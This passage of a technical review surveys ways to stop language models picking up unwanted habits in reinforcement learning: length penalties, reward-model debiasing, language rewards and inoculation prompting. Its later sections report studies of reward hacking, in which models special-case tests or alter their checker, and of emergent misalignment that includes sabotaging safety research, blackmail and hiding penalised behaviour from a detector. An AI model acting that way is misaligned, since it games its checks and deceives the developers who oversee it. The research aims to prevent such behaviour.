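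Stronger corrections, with a maximum reduction of 50% or more, made training collapse, possibly because connecting words hold a long solution together even when they carry little information. In another test, the researchers told the model the true answer and used the resulting changes to decide whether to reinforce or penalise the most sensitive tokens. This reversed the direction of the update for only about 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but the error in assigning credit created a new habit. Within about 30 updates, the model was endlessly repeating words such as "the" and "but".

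Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, come closest to a factorial design. They replay a trajectory with a random subset of its actions replaced, and use each replay to update the credit of every step. The credit follows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a player's contribution over all the groups the player could join. The shares add up to the total, and a player who never makes a difference gets nothing. An exact calculation for 20 actions would involve about a million subsets, so they sample subsets at random.

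This worked well in small simulated environments, but it would be harder to apply to an incidental habit in a language model, for two reasons. First, a replay can reuse the recorded events whenever it returns to the same state as the original, but changed text never returns to the same state, so the model would have to generate everything after the first change again. Second, Li and colleagues draw the replacement actions from the current policy during training. If the model writes a phrase 99% of the time, the replacement will nearly always be the same phrase, and the replay will provide almost no evidence about the phrase's effect. Their method also allows drawing replacements from another policy, which would supply the alternative phrases.

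### Reward models trained on pairs

A program that checks the final answer usually ignores style, but a reward model may reward it directly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For each trait, they compared human judgements on 100 pairs with the choices of four reward models. The models' choices differed from people's in about 40% of pairs. The traits correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with the models' preferences (+0.36).

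The reward models' training data offers a partial explanation. When only one of two answers used a list, the people who labelled the data chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, so a small imbalance in the data can accompany a strong preference in the model.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the version with more of the trait was labelled as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Overall scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed. However, this labelling teaches the models to penalise the trait rather than ignore it, which could create the opposite bias for list formatting, where their preferences were already fairly close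 to people's.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a way to train a reward model to ignore features that shouldn't matter. Some training pairs differ in one real quality, such as accuracy, and have a clear winner. Others differ only in irrelevant features, and the model learns to score them as ties. The method can create ties by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so their difference in quality no longer counts, but their differences in style remain. The trainer doesn't need to name those differences, but they must be present in the two answers.

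Some pairs are impossible to make. For reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution, *CoLD* (2025) points out that nobody can observe the same step with its correctness removed and its length unchanged. It instead trains a second network to predict the part of the score that depends on length, and trains the main model so that its scores correlate less with length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a correction applied when a finished reward model scores an answer, based on counts of features such as characters, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. Both methods work only on features that the trainer has already identified and can measure.

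Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid that requirement in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They divide the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part, which determines the score, and a remainder. They train a second network to predict human preferences from the remainder, and adjust the representation during training to make this impossible. They report that the reward model became less sensitive to length and flattery, and that language models trained on its scores performed better.

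It isn't clear why this division should separate what causes people's preferences from what merely correlates with them. If people in the data usually preferred longer answers, length helps predict their preferences, so removing everything predictive from the remainder would tend to leave length in the part that determines the score. The method also limits how much information that part can hold, which may exclude weaker cues. But without examples where the longer answer isn't the better one, we can't tell from the data alone whether people wanted length or quality.

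### Finding an effect and removing a habit

None of these experiments counted an incidental habit in a language model before and after training with pairs. Most measured accuracy or reward-model scores. Khandoga and colleagues report only accuracy for their trained models. He and colleagues also tracked length, and their method's responses grew to about 11,500 tokens while those from ordinary GRPO stayed at or below about 10,000. They did not report whether the trained model wrote "Wait" or "But" less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured a change in reward models' preferences, which is only indirect evidence about the habits of a language model trained with those reward models.

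A paired test can show that "let me double-check" has no effect, but that doesn't give the trainer a reason to remove it. Even with perfect credit assignment, the model would keep writing the phrase after 80% of lists, so it would still appear more often as lists became more common.

The trainer could put both members of each pair into the update, but this has its own bias. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the phrase follows a list, and the trainer updates on the result as if the model had written it. Rollouts with a list have an average advantage of +0.4 (a 70% success rate against an average of 50%, divided by σ = 0.5). For a two-way choice, reinforcing an option moves its controlling parameter by one minus the option's current probability, which is 0.2 for the phrase and 0.8 in the other direction for its absence. The average push on the phrase is

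0.4 × (0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8) = −0.12

so it becomes rarer after a list. If the model had started by writing it after 20% of lists, the push would be +0.12. In both cases the successful rollouts teach the model to imitate the coin toss, because the phrase itself earns nothing. A trainer can exploit this by leaving the phrase out more often than the model would, or can exclude the inserted words from the update to avoid it. Excluding them keeps the measurement clean, but the phrase then gets no direct push in either direction.

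## What does penalising a suspected habit cost?

Paired rollouts can show that a phrase earns nothing, but outcome reward then gives the model no reason to drop it. A penalty does. Soubki and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that a trainer could subtract a multiple of the habit from the task reward R:

R′ = R − λs

Here s is the habit's score in a rollout and λ is the weight of the penalty. The trainer needs a detector, a program or model that scores each rollout for the habit. This rules out some good measures, such as Soubki and colleagues' test for deference, which compares the answers to two versions of a question and so can't score one answer alone.

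### The weight that cancels the correlation

Subtracting λs changes the covariance between reward and habit to

Cov(R′, s) = Cov(R, s) − λ Var(s)

which is zero when

λ = Cov(R, s) / Var(s)

For a habit that is either present or absent, this weight equals p₁ − p₀, the difference in success rate between rollouts with the habit and rollouts without it. In the example of eight rollouts, the covariance is 0.125 and the variance is 0.25, so the weight is 0.5. A success scores 0.5 with "let me double-check" and 1 without it, while a failure scores −0.5 with the phrase and 0 without it. The average score is 0.25 in both groups, so training neither encourages nor discourages the phrase overall.

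The table shows how far each kind of rollout's reward is above or below that group's average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Weight λ | Success with phrase | Success without phrase | Failure with phrase | Failure without phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | +1.25 | −1.25 | +0.25 |

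At a penalty weight of 1, a correct answer with the phrase earns no more reward than a wrong answer without it. At 1.5, training discourages the correct answer and reinforces the wrong one. On easy prompts, a smaller weight is enough to discourage correct answers that contain the phrase. If the model solves a prompt 90% of the time and writes the phrase in half of its rollouts, any weight above 0.2 makes those answers less likely.

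The formula doesn't depend on why the habit is correlated with success. If double-checking really raised the success rate from 25% to 75%, the same weight of 0.5 would cancel its entire benefit. A trainer therefore has good reason to run a paired test before choosing a penalty.

If the phrase is useless, any fixed positive penalty weight should eventually remove it, because an answer always scores better under the penalty without it. The penalty makes the phrase less likely after each list, but useful lists become more common and bring more phrases with them. At the weight that cancels the correlation, these two effects roughly balance at first. A larger weight mainly removes the phrase sooner, at a greater risk to correct answers.

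### Keeping the weight up to date

The zero-correlation weight changes as the model learns. When half of the rollouts had lists, success rates with and without the phrase differed by 24 points. If lists spread to 90% of rollouts and the phrase follows them as often as before, the difference shrinks to about 11 points (69% against 58%). A trainer who kept the weight at 0.24 would then be using about twice the weight needed to cancel the correlation.

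Soubki and colleagues saw signs of such a change inside a model. They tracked 15 features of the internal activity of Qwen3.5-2B-Base over 20 updates on grade-school mathematics. The features most correlated with reward at the start generally rose but levelled off after three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. Their correlation with reward may have weakened, or they may have had little room left to grow.

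A habit may also be too rare at the start of training to measure. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often R1-Zero, an early version of the model, wrote "wait" while reconsidering its work. The word was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. Early rollouts would have given a trainer almost no data for estimating a weight.

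Some length penalties adjust their weight during training, but they aim for a certain length or accuracy, not zero correlation. *LACONIC* (2026) describes setting a budget for average response length and varying the weight to enforce it. With budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average length soon fell below the budget and then stayed close to it. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method by Su and Cardie that changes the weight according to the model's current accuracy. A trainer could similarly set a target frequency for a phrase and reduce the penalty once the model reaches it.

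Under GRPO, the effect of a constant penalty weight varies between prompts. Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt succeed and four contain the phrase. Without a penalty, this prompt produces no update. With a penalty of weight λ, the rewards are 1 and 1 − λ, their standard deviation is λ/2, and the advantages are +1 and −1 for any positive λ. A weight of 0.01 therefore has the same effect on this prompt's update as a weight of 0.5. As the model improves, every rollout succeeds for more prompts, and the penalty accounts for more of the update. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation avoids this, as does calculating the standard deviation over a whole batch.

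### Penalties on length

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, tend to write more as reinforcement learning proceeds. Longer responses take more computing time, so developers often penalise length. They measure it by counting tokens, which is exact but can't distinguish padding from useful work.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with penalties of different strengths. One of their methods, ALP, uses the reward

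R′ = correct − β × length × max(accuracy on the prompt, 1/G)

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and G is the number of rollouts per prompt, here 16. With β = 0.0001, one of the settings they ran, a 5,000-token response loses 0.45 on a prompt the model solves 90% of the time but only 0.05 on one it solves 10% of the time. Another method, RLOO-LP, penalises only correct answers and compares each with other correct answers to the same prompt. At full strength, a correct answer of average length scores 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation longer scores 0.27.

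Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On the 2024 AIME competition, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens under its best penalty, and 19.5% with over 12,000 tokens under no penalty. But on the 2025 competition, its accuracy rose with response length, from 13.3% to 21.5% across the penalty settings. A trainer who had tested only the 2024 problems would have concluded that the extra length was harmful.

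Nohara and colleagues then compared each model's individual answers with its most frequent answer to each problem. As responses got longer, the most frequent answer was correct on more problems. This was true even where individual answers had stopped getting more accurate because they had become more scattered. A length penalty that appears to help when answers are scored individually could therefore reduce accuracy for someone who samples many answers and takes a majority vote.

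The losses under strong penalties persisted when every run had the same computing time, which gave the models with short responses more updates, so they were not simply due to less training text. The best weight varied between models and methods, so finding it took a series of training runs. One run with β = 0.0001 failed outright, though a second attempt with the same settings succeeded.

Larger models can lose accuracy too. *Length Value Model* (2026) reports results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 2025 AIME. The original model scored 60.0% with an average of 6,595 tokens, while a version trained with a length penalty scored 51.3% with 5,599. Steering the original model towards shorter answers as it wrote, without retraining it, gave 54.2% with answers about the same length as the trained version's. Shorter answers may therefore account for most of the loss and the training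 for the rest, but the two shortened versions differ by less than one problem on a 30-problem exam.

In *DLER* (2025), NVIDIA researchers dispute that such losses are inevitable and blame them on poor optimisation. They used the crudest length penalty, cutting off responses at a limit, and reduced output length by over 70% while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods. Their changes to the optimisation included normalising rewards over the whole batch, which stops tiny penalties from having full strength on easy prompts.

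Some of Nohara and colleagues' preliminary runs support this explanation. When they made several updates from each batch of rollouts, response length and accuracy fell together. Making one update per batch fixed both problems. But with better optimisation, removing useful steps can still reduce accuracy. Models that start with very long responses may have more waste to cut, which could explain part of *DLER*'s success.

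The effect of a penalty also depends on how the trainer distributes it. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a penalty on the whole rollout shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning by over 56% on average. A fixed penalty for every step severely reduced the model's AIME scores. Spreading the total penalty evenly over the steps kept average accuracy at 53.4%. The paper's own method, which distributes the penalty unevenly, matched that accuracy with shorter reasoning that averaged 3,486 tokens.

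Nohara and colleagues tried discarding long rollouts instead of penalising them. They trained two models on only the eight shortest of every 16 responses, but the responses got longer. They suspect this happened because training never included the long wrong answers and so never discouraged them. Removing every rollout that contains an unwanted phrase could likewise make the phrase more common.

### Reward models that favour length

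If a reward model prefers long answers, the trainer can correct the reward model instead of penalising the policy. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) had already identified a spurious correlation between reward models' scores and response length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a method similar to *CoLD*'s, in which a second network estimates the length bias and the reward model's own training loss includes a penalty:

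loss = |ρ(r, r̂)| + preference loss

Here ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores r and the scores r̂ that the second network predicts. The preference loss trains the reward model to agree with human judgements. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, which keeps the estimate of the bias up to date as the reward model changes.

The harm from penalising length depends on whether length ever reflects quality. If people prefer more complete answers and those tend to be longer, driving the correlation between length and reward to zero removes some of the reward for completeness. The preference loss counteracts this but doesn't guarantee the right balance.

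Guo and colleagues avoided a penalty by choosing 66,000 preference pairs in which preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths overall. This removes length as a clue in the data but doesn't protect against other biases. In one of their runs, the reward model's scores kept rising while the language model got worse at competitive programming. In the second stage of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

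### Keeping to one language

DeepSeek-R1's developers also knowingly accepted a trade-off to change a habit. R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning, particularly English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This works like a penalty with a weight of 1 on words in other languages, so a response loses 0.2 if a fifth of the words in its reasoning are in another language.

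DeepSeek-R1's developers tested the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. Adding it kept language consistency stable and mathematics scores comparable, but coding scores fell slightly. The developers accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read. The test doesn't establish how much performance the far larger DeepSeek-R1 lost.

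*Magistral* (2025) describes a smaller reward, a bonus of 0.1 when a classifier found the same language in the problem, the reasoning and the answer. Mistral's developers also translated 10% of their English problems into six other languages. The model learned to follow the user's language and, according to its developers, kept its reasoning performance. Because they combined the bonus with more varied prompts, it isn't clear how much the bonus contributed.

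Mixing languages may also be useful. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that making models reason in Latin or Chinese script significantly improved their results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. A reward for reasoning in the language of the question would discourage this. The paper also found that DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages despite its training, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it may answer questions in other languages in English.

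The formula for DeepSeek-R1's language reward counts only words in the reasoning, so switching language in the final answer doesn't lower the reward. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scored the reasoning and the final answer separately. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the answers stayed in the right language for English and Chinese but not for several other languages. That model learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and not from the language reward, so the result doesn't test the reward directly, but it does show why a detector should examine both the reasoning and the answer.

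### What the detector misses

If a detector recognises only one form of a habit, the model can switch to another. Suppose that after a list the model writes "let me double-check" 80% of the time, an equivalent phrase that the detector misses 1% of the time, and neither 19% of the time. If the penalty eliminates the first phrase and the other two options keep their relative frequencies, the equivalent phrase rises only to 5%. But if checking helps the model succeed, reward favours the equivalent phrase over not checking, and the model may come to use it every time. In both cases, the detector would no longer find the habit.

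More generally, penalising the visible signs of a behaviour can teach a model to hide the signs while keeping the behaviour.

A penalty can also overcorrect and create the opposite habit. Suppose a user hints at one answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model's working gives that answer a 40% chance of being right and each of the other three 20%. Penalising agreement with a weight of 0.3 reduces the average reward for the hinted answer from 0.4 to 0.1. Each of the others still averages 0.2, so training favours an answer that is half as likely to be right. The model learns to contradict users because the detector counts sensible agreement as deference.

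Penalising length can likewise produce answers too short to solve the problem. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns that accuracy collapses once responses fall below the length a model needs, and that some penalties punish particular correct answers far too heavily. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) tried to prevent this by centring the length adjustment on zero among correct answers, so that only better accuracy could raise a group's total reward. The model still sometimes became less accurate as its reasoning got shorter, because a short correct answer scored higher than a long one in the same group and the update therefore favoured brevity.

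A penalty also affects whatever accompanies the habit. As R1-Zero's responses grew longer, Guo and colleagues counted five to seven times as many words such as "verify", "wrong" and "check". Penalising length could reduce this checking along with the padding, and earlier experiments with the number game Countdown suggest that checking can help a great deal. Anyone who penalises length would therefore benefit from counting checks and corrections too, because the average token count doesn't show whether they are disappearing.

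### Penalty or variation?

A penalty changes what the model is rewarded for and requires a detector, while variation leaves the reward unchanged but requires overlap, meaning that some rollouts in a group have the habit and others don't. A penalty can work with less overlap, but it still needs some. Once a phrase appears in 99% of rollouts, every rollout in a group usually contains it, so subtracting the same amount from each reward leaves the advantages unchanged. Length is easier to penalise because almost any two rollouts differ in length.

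Limited overlap also makes a penalty more dangerous. Suppose seven of eight rollouts contain the phrase and five of those succeed, while the only rollout without it fails. With a penalty weight of 1, that failure scores 0, the same as the five correct answers, and gets a positive advantage. If deliberate variation produced a few successes without the phrase, the update would reinforce them more strongly than the failure.

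A penalty suits a habit such as the choice of quotation marks in Python, because a program can detect it exactly and removing it does no harm. Variation works better for deference, because adding some wrong hints discourages blind copying but still rewards agreement with the right hints. The trainer then doesn't need a detector to tell sensible agreement from deference.

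## Can asking for a habit in training keep it from being learned?

In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds a request for the unwanted habit to the training prompts, trains on the same examples or tasks as before, and leaves the request out when people use the model. The trainer hopes the model will learn the habit as something to do on request, and learn everything else as usual. The trainer has to know which habit to prevent, but doesn't need a detector or rollouts without the habit.

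Two groups published the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Inoculation Prompting* using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of example answers. Nevan Wichers led the other group.

### Less left to learn

Suppose all the example answers are in Spanish and in capital letters, but the trainer wants the model to learn only the capitals. Imitating a choice, like reinforcing it, pushes the model towards that choice by one minus its current probability. If the model would answer an English question in Spanish 1% of the time, each example pushes it towards Spanish by 0.99. If adding "You always speak in Spanish" to the prompt raises that probability to 98%, the push falls to 0.02. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards them stays as strong as before.

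Tan and colleagues explain their results in much this way. The instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. Any change that training still causes may also become tied to the instruction, so that the model learns to speak Spanish when told to.

With outcome reward, an instruction that the model nearly always obeys removes overlap. If it raises the habit's share of rollouts, q, from 50% to 98%, the factor q(1 − q) in the net push falls from 0.25 to about 0.02. Ignoring σ, the same difference in success rates then produces about a thirteenth of the push. An instruction that the model obeys only sometimes can strengthen the push instead. If it raises q from 1% to 50%, the push becomes about 25 times as strong, although what the model learns may then apply only when the instruction is present.

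The arithmetic also suggests that inoculation won't remove a habit the model already has. A model that often writes "let me double-check" would presumably keep writing it after the instruction was removed.

### Spanish and capital letters

Tan and colleagues ran the Spanish test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They trained the model on grade-school mathematics problems with the answers rewritten in capitalised Spanish, then tested it on ordinary conversations that didn't ask for either habit. When the training prompts hadn't asked for either habit, the model picked up both. When they included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model almost never spoke Spanish in the test but still often wrote in capitals. With an instruction to use capitals instead, it never used them in the test but still spoke Spanish. The separation wasn't perfect, because the Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals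 less well. This didn't happen with Qwen2.5-7B.

In another test, half of the example answers were in Spanish and half in French. After training without any added instruction, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to answer in Spanish, the trained model reliably answered in French.

The researchers then studied emergent misalignment, using three sets of examples known or found to cause it: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training nearly eliminated misaligned answers to unrelated questions for all three sets. The instruction kept the models from learning the general malice it described, but they still showed the narrow behaviour from the examples, such as writing insecure code.

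An instruction's meaning affects whether it works. In training on insecure code, a control prompt that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention errors in the code gave no protection. In another experiment, the researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to use capitals when told "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit request did, which supports the explanation that an instruction works by making the habit likely. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

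All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and Tan and colleagues left open whether the method would work in reinforcement learning. In that setting, the model generates its own training data, so an instruction that asks for a habit also changes that data.

### Cheating on coding tasks

Most of the evidence from reinforcement learning concerns reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the checker, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Hacking earns reward directly, so it isn't an incidental habit. However, it can lead to emergent misalignment, in which the model also misbehaves outside the training tasks, and that misbehaviour earns no reward during training.

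In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model knowledge of several reward hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training in which the hacks worked. The model learned to hack, and it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users, and try to sabotage safety research.

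Safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Three remedies were effective: preventing the hacks, making the safety training more diverse, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. Preventing hacks requires the developer to know about them, and diverse safety training has to cover the situations where the model would misbehave. The third remedy, an inoculation prompt, took a sentence or so. The model still learned to hack, but *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 75–90% reduction in misalignment.

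Unlike the instructions Tan and colleagues used, this one permits the hacking but never asks for the misalignment, so adding up the pushes from training doesn't directly explain the result. More likely, the model had learned from its original training data to associate cheating with bad intentions, and permission made the cheating poor evidence of them.

Attempts to reproduce the result outside Anthropic have had mixed success. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests the model could pass by hacking. Misalignment was scored as an average of ten measures, including attempts at blackmail and at framing a colleague. Five runs that learned to hack without an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with the prompt also hacked, but their scores were very similar to those of models that never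 learned to hack.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models from the OLMo and GPT-OSS families at the UK AI Security Institute. The models consistently learned to hack but only sometimes became misaligned. Of the prompts compared, average misalignment was highest with one that asked the model to hack. In reply to a reader, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret. Even the most misaligned runs with hints in the prompt averaged only about 4% to 6% misalignment, so an inoculation prompt had little to prevent.

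An instruction can also keep the hacking itself from becoming a default. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a version of the number game in which a model can alter the program that checks its answer. With an inoculation prompt, two Qwen models exploited this loophole in nearly 100% of training attempts, but they almost never did so after the researchers removed the prompt. But such a model probably gets little practice at the game, since it can earn its reward without doing any arithmetic. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites a benchmark by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against hacking in reinforcement learning.

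Another drawback listed by Riché and colleagues is that the instruction can shift exploration towards unwanted strategies. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has still used the method for Claude Opus 4.6 in high-risk training settings and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

Jose and Stastny also tried training without an instruction in the prompts. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment. The model's stated opinion of hacking was a poor guide to what it would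 learn from practising it, though they tested only one model and developers can train on far more text than this.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

Inoculation adds a request for the habit at training time. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, 2025) did the reverse. They asked for the habit while the model wrote its answers, then removed the request before training on them. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for them. It wrote special cases in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and filtered out any remaining hacks. This left 146 examples, many of which they checked by hand.

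After training on these examples without the request, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind, even though every example ended in an honest solution. Training on the same answers with the request left in made it hack less.

The reasoning before the answers may explain this. It mentioned a test case in half of the examples, an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and a mistake in a test in 20%. A model with an ordinary prompt would seldom write such reasoning but would usually answer honestly. If it would think about passing the tests 5% of the time and answer honestly 90% of the time, training would push it towards the reasoning with a strength of 0.95 and towards honesty with a strength of only 0.1. The reasoning could then cause more hacks than the extra honesty prevents.

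The researchers also report that training on honest answers without the request in the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. A reader pointed out that the ordinary training had kept the request in the prompt. The request had in effect served as an inoculation prompt, which makes the similarity less surprising.

Turner thinks the result supports a view he has held since 2022, that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. Another reader, commenting on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, objected that the experiment shows only that the reasoning a model writes affects what it learns. In this reader's view, it doesn't show that the hidden computation behind the text matters too, because the gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the same tokens more likely, and that change could involve a different computation.

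Tests on other models favour the narrower claim. GPT-4o also hacked more after training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training, hacked less after it, but every model hacked more than it did after training with the request left in. None of these other models had generated the answers, so at least part of the effect came from the text itself. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which may also have picked up patterns specific to its own writing. Azarbal and colleagues had not tried training on the answers without their reasoning, which would be a useful further test.

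The text can't be the whole explanation either. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained on identical Spanish answers learned different habits depending on the instruction that preceded the answers. The gradient depends on the computation the model runs on the prompt and answer together during the update. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and is then trained on it with the same prompt, so this computation is almost the same as the one that produced the answer. That makes it hard to tell which of the two matters.

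### Habits that wait for a prompt

An inoculated model can still show the habit if something in its prompt resembles the training instruction. Tan and colleagues found that system prompts about writing code could bring out misalignment in models inoculated against it, even though the prompts weren't used in training and didn't ask for misbehaviour. Riché and colleagues found the same weakness with prompts that shared keywords with the instruction, copied its structure or negated it. A deployed model might receive such a prompt by accident.

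Such habits are conditional on a feature of the training prompts. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed prompt can have this effect, regardless of its meaning. For instance, when a model was trained on bad medical advice with an irrelevant prompt about a chess player, misalignment was partly suppressed in tests without that prompt. Some of the apparent success of inoculation may therefore come from changing the prompt between training and testing. This can't explain all of it, because Tan and colleagues' control prompt didn't work. In Riché and Warncke's version of the Spanish test, irrelevant prompts even made both habits carry over more strongly.

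If training ties everything to the instruction, the model may lose wanted habits along with unwanted ones. Riché and Warncke trained a model to answer in French while inoculating it against capitals. A single fixed instruction suppressed the French almost entirely, while using many different wordings restored it and kept capitals rare. But when they varied the wording for insecure code, the protection against misalignment disappeared. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between conditions mean little.

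Inoculation also depends on the model being able and willing to follow the instruction. Riché and colleagues tested three habits that a prompt could not reliably produce: writing in an unfamiliar cipher, hate speech from a model trained to refuse it, and flattery from a model with no training in following instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods for these habits and failed to prevent the cipher or the hate speech.

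### Adding clean examples

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) combines inoculation with overlap. Its method, stratified inoculation, requires a small set of clean examples that show the wanted habit without the unwanted one. These receive varied ordinary prompts, including some that forbid the unwanted habit, while all other examples receive the inoculation prompt. In the main experiments, the clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of the training.

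Across six combinations of model and habit, this suppressed the unwanted habit better than plain inoculation and, on average, preserved more of the wanted one. Repeating the clean examples equally often with the inoculation prompt worked less well, so the ordinary prompts helped. Repetition also made up for a shortage of clean data, as the 5% set suppressed the habit about as well as five or ten times as many distinct clean examples without repetition. Mistaking a bad example for a clean one did considerable harm, while the opposite mistake did little, so a trainer should accept only examples that are very likely to be clean.

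The model could still show the unwanted habit when asked to. Replacing up to half of the examples under the inoculation prompt with clean ones reduced this roughly in proportion to the share replaced. But Africa and Holmes found that after stratified inoculation against emergent misalignment, models given the training instruction still gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time in the cases where the test was informative.

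They replaced the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type. Before the main training, they taught the model what the token meant using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the habit, and they removed the token before deployment. Typing the English instruction then produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time. Two further tests on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters show that the benefit depends on the habit:

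| Habit | Request in the test prompt? | No inoculation | Stratified inoculation | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that works only for the given tests | No | 96.3% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| | Yes | 96.1% | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | No | 29.8% | 17.7% | 27.4% |
| | Yes | 73.2% | 50.3% | 61.5% |

For code, the new token lowered the rate of the habit when users asked for it to about its level before training (31.5%). For agreement with wrong answers, the token gave hardly any protection when nobody asked for the habit, and the English instruction did better. Africa and Holmes conclude that the token hides a habit behind an input users can't reach and doesn't delete it. In two of the three models they tested, attackers with access to the model's parameters could recover part of the habit.

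### Supplying the habit without words

A trainer can also produce the habit during training by acting on the network directly. In preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the trainer pushes the network towards the unwanted habit by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. Training then puts less pressure on the parameters to change in that direction, and the trainer removes the vector before deployment. This seems to work for some habits that a prompt can't produce. Steering performed well in two of Riché and colleagues' three tests of such habits.

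Their own method uses adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to the model. They train one, the inoculation adapter, to produce the unwanted habit, then freeze it and attach it while a second adapter learns from the main data. Afterward they keep only the second. The inoculation adapter needs its own examples of the habit, but these can come from an unrelated subject. To prevent misalignment from dangerous sports advice, for instance, the researchers trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 general conversations rewritten to be misaligned.

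Inoculation adapters worked well for all three habits that prompts couldn't produce. In the cipher test, the example answers were in enciphered French. The model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an ordinary French word in that training. Fewer prompts could bring a habit back after training with the adapters, too.

Averaged over nine tests, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted habits but preserved less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompts or steering did. A version that learns when to weaken the adapter preserved about as much as steering and suppressed the unwanted habits more. The confidence intervals were too wide to establish the size of these advantages. Africa and Holmes tried an inoculation adapter on dangerous sports advice. It made typed requests less effective in two of three models, but it also erased the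 wanted habit of including historical background.

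## Can variation reach a habit nobody has named?

Inoculation prompts, penalties and paired rollouts only work on a habit that someone has already identified. Experimenters in other fields guard against factors they don't know about by assigning treatments at random.

### What a random draw balances

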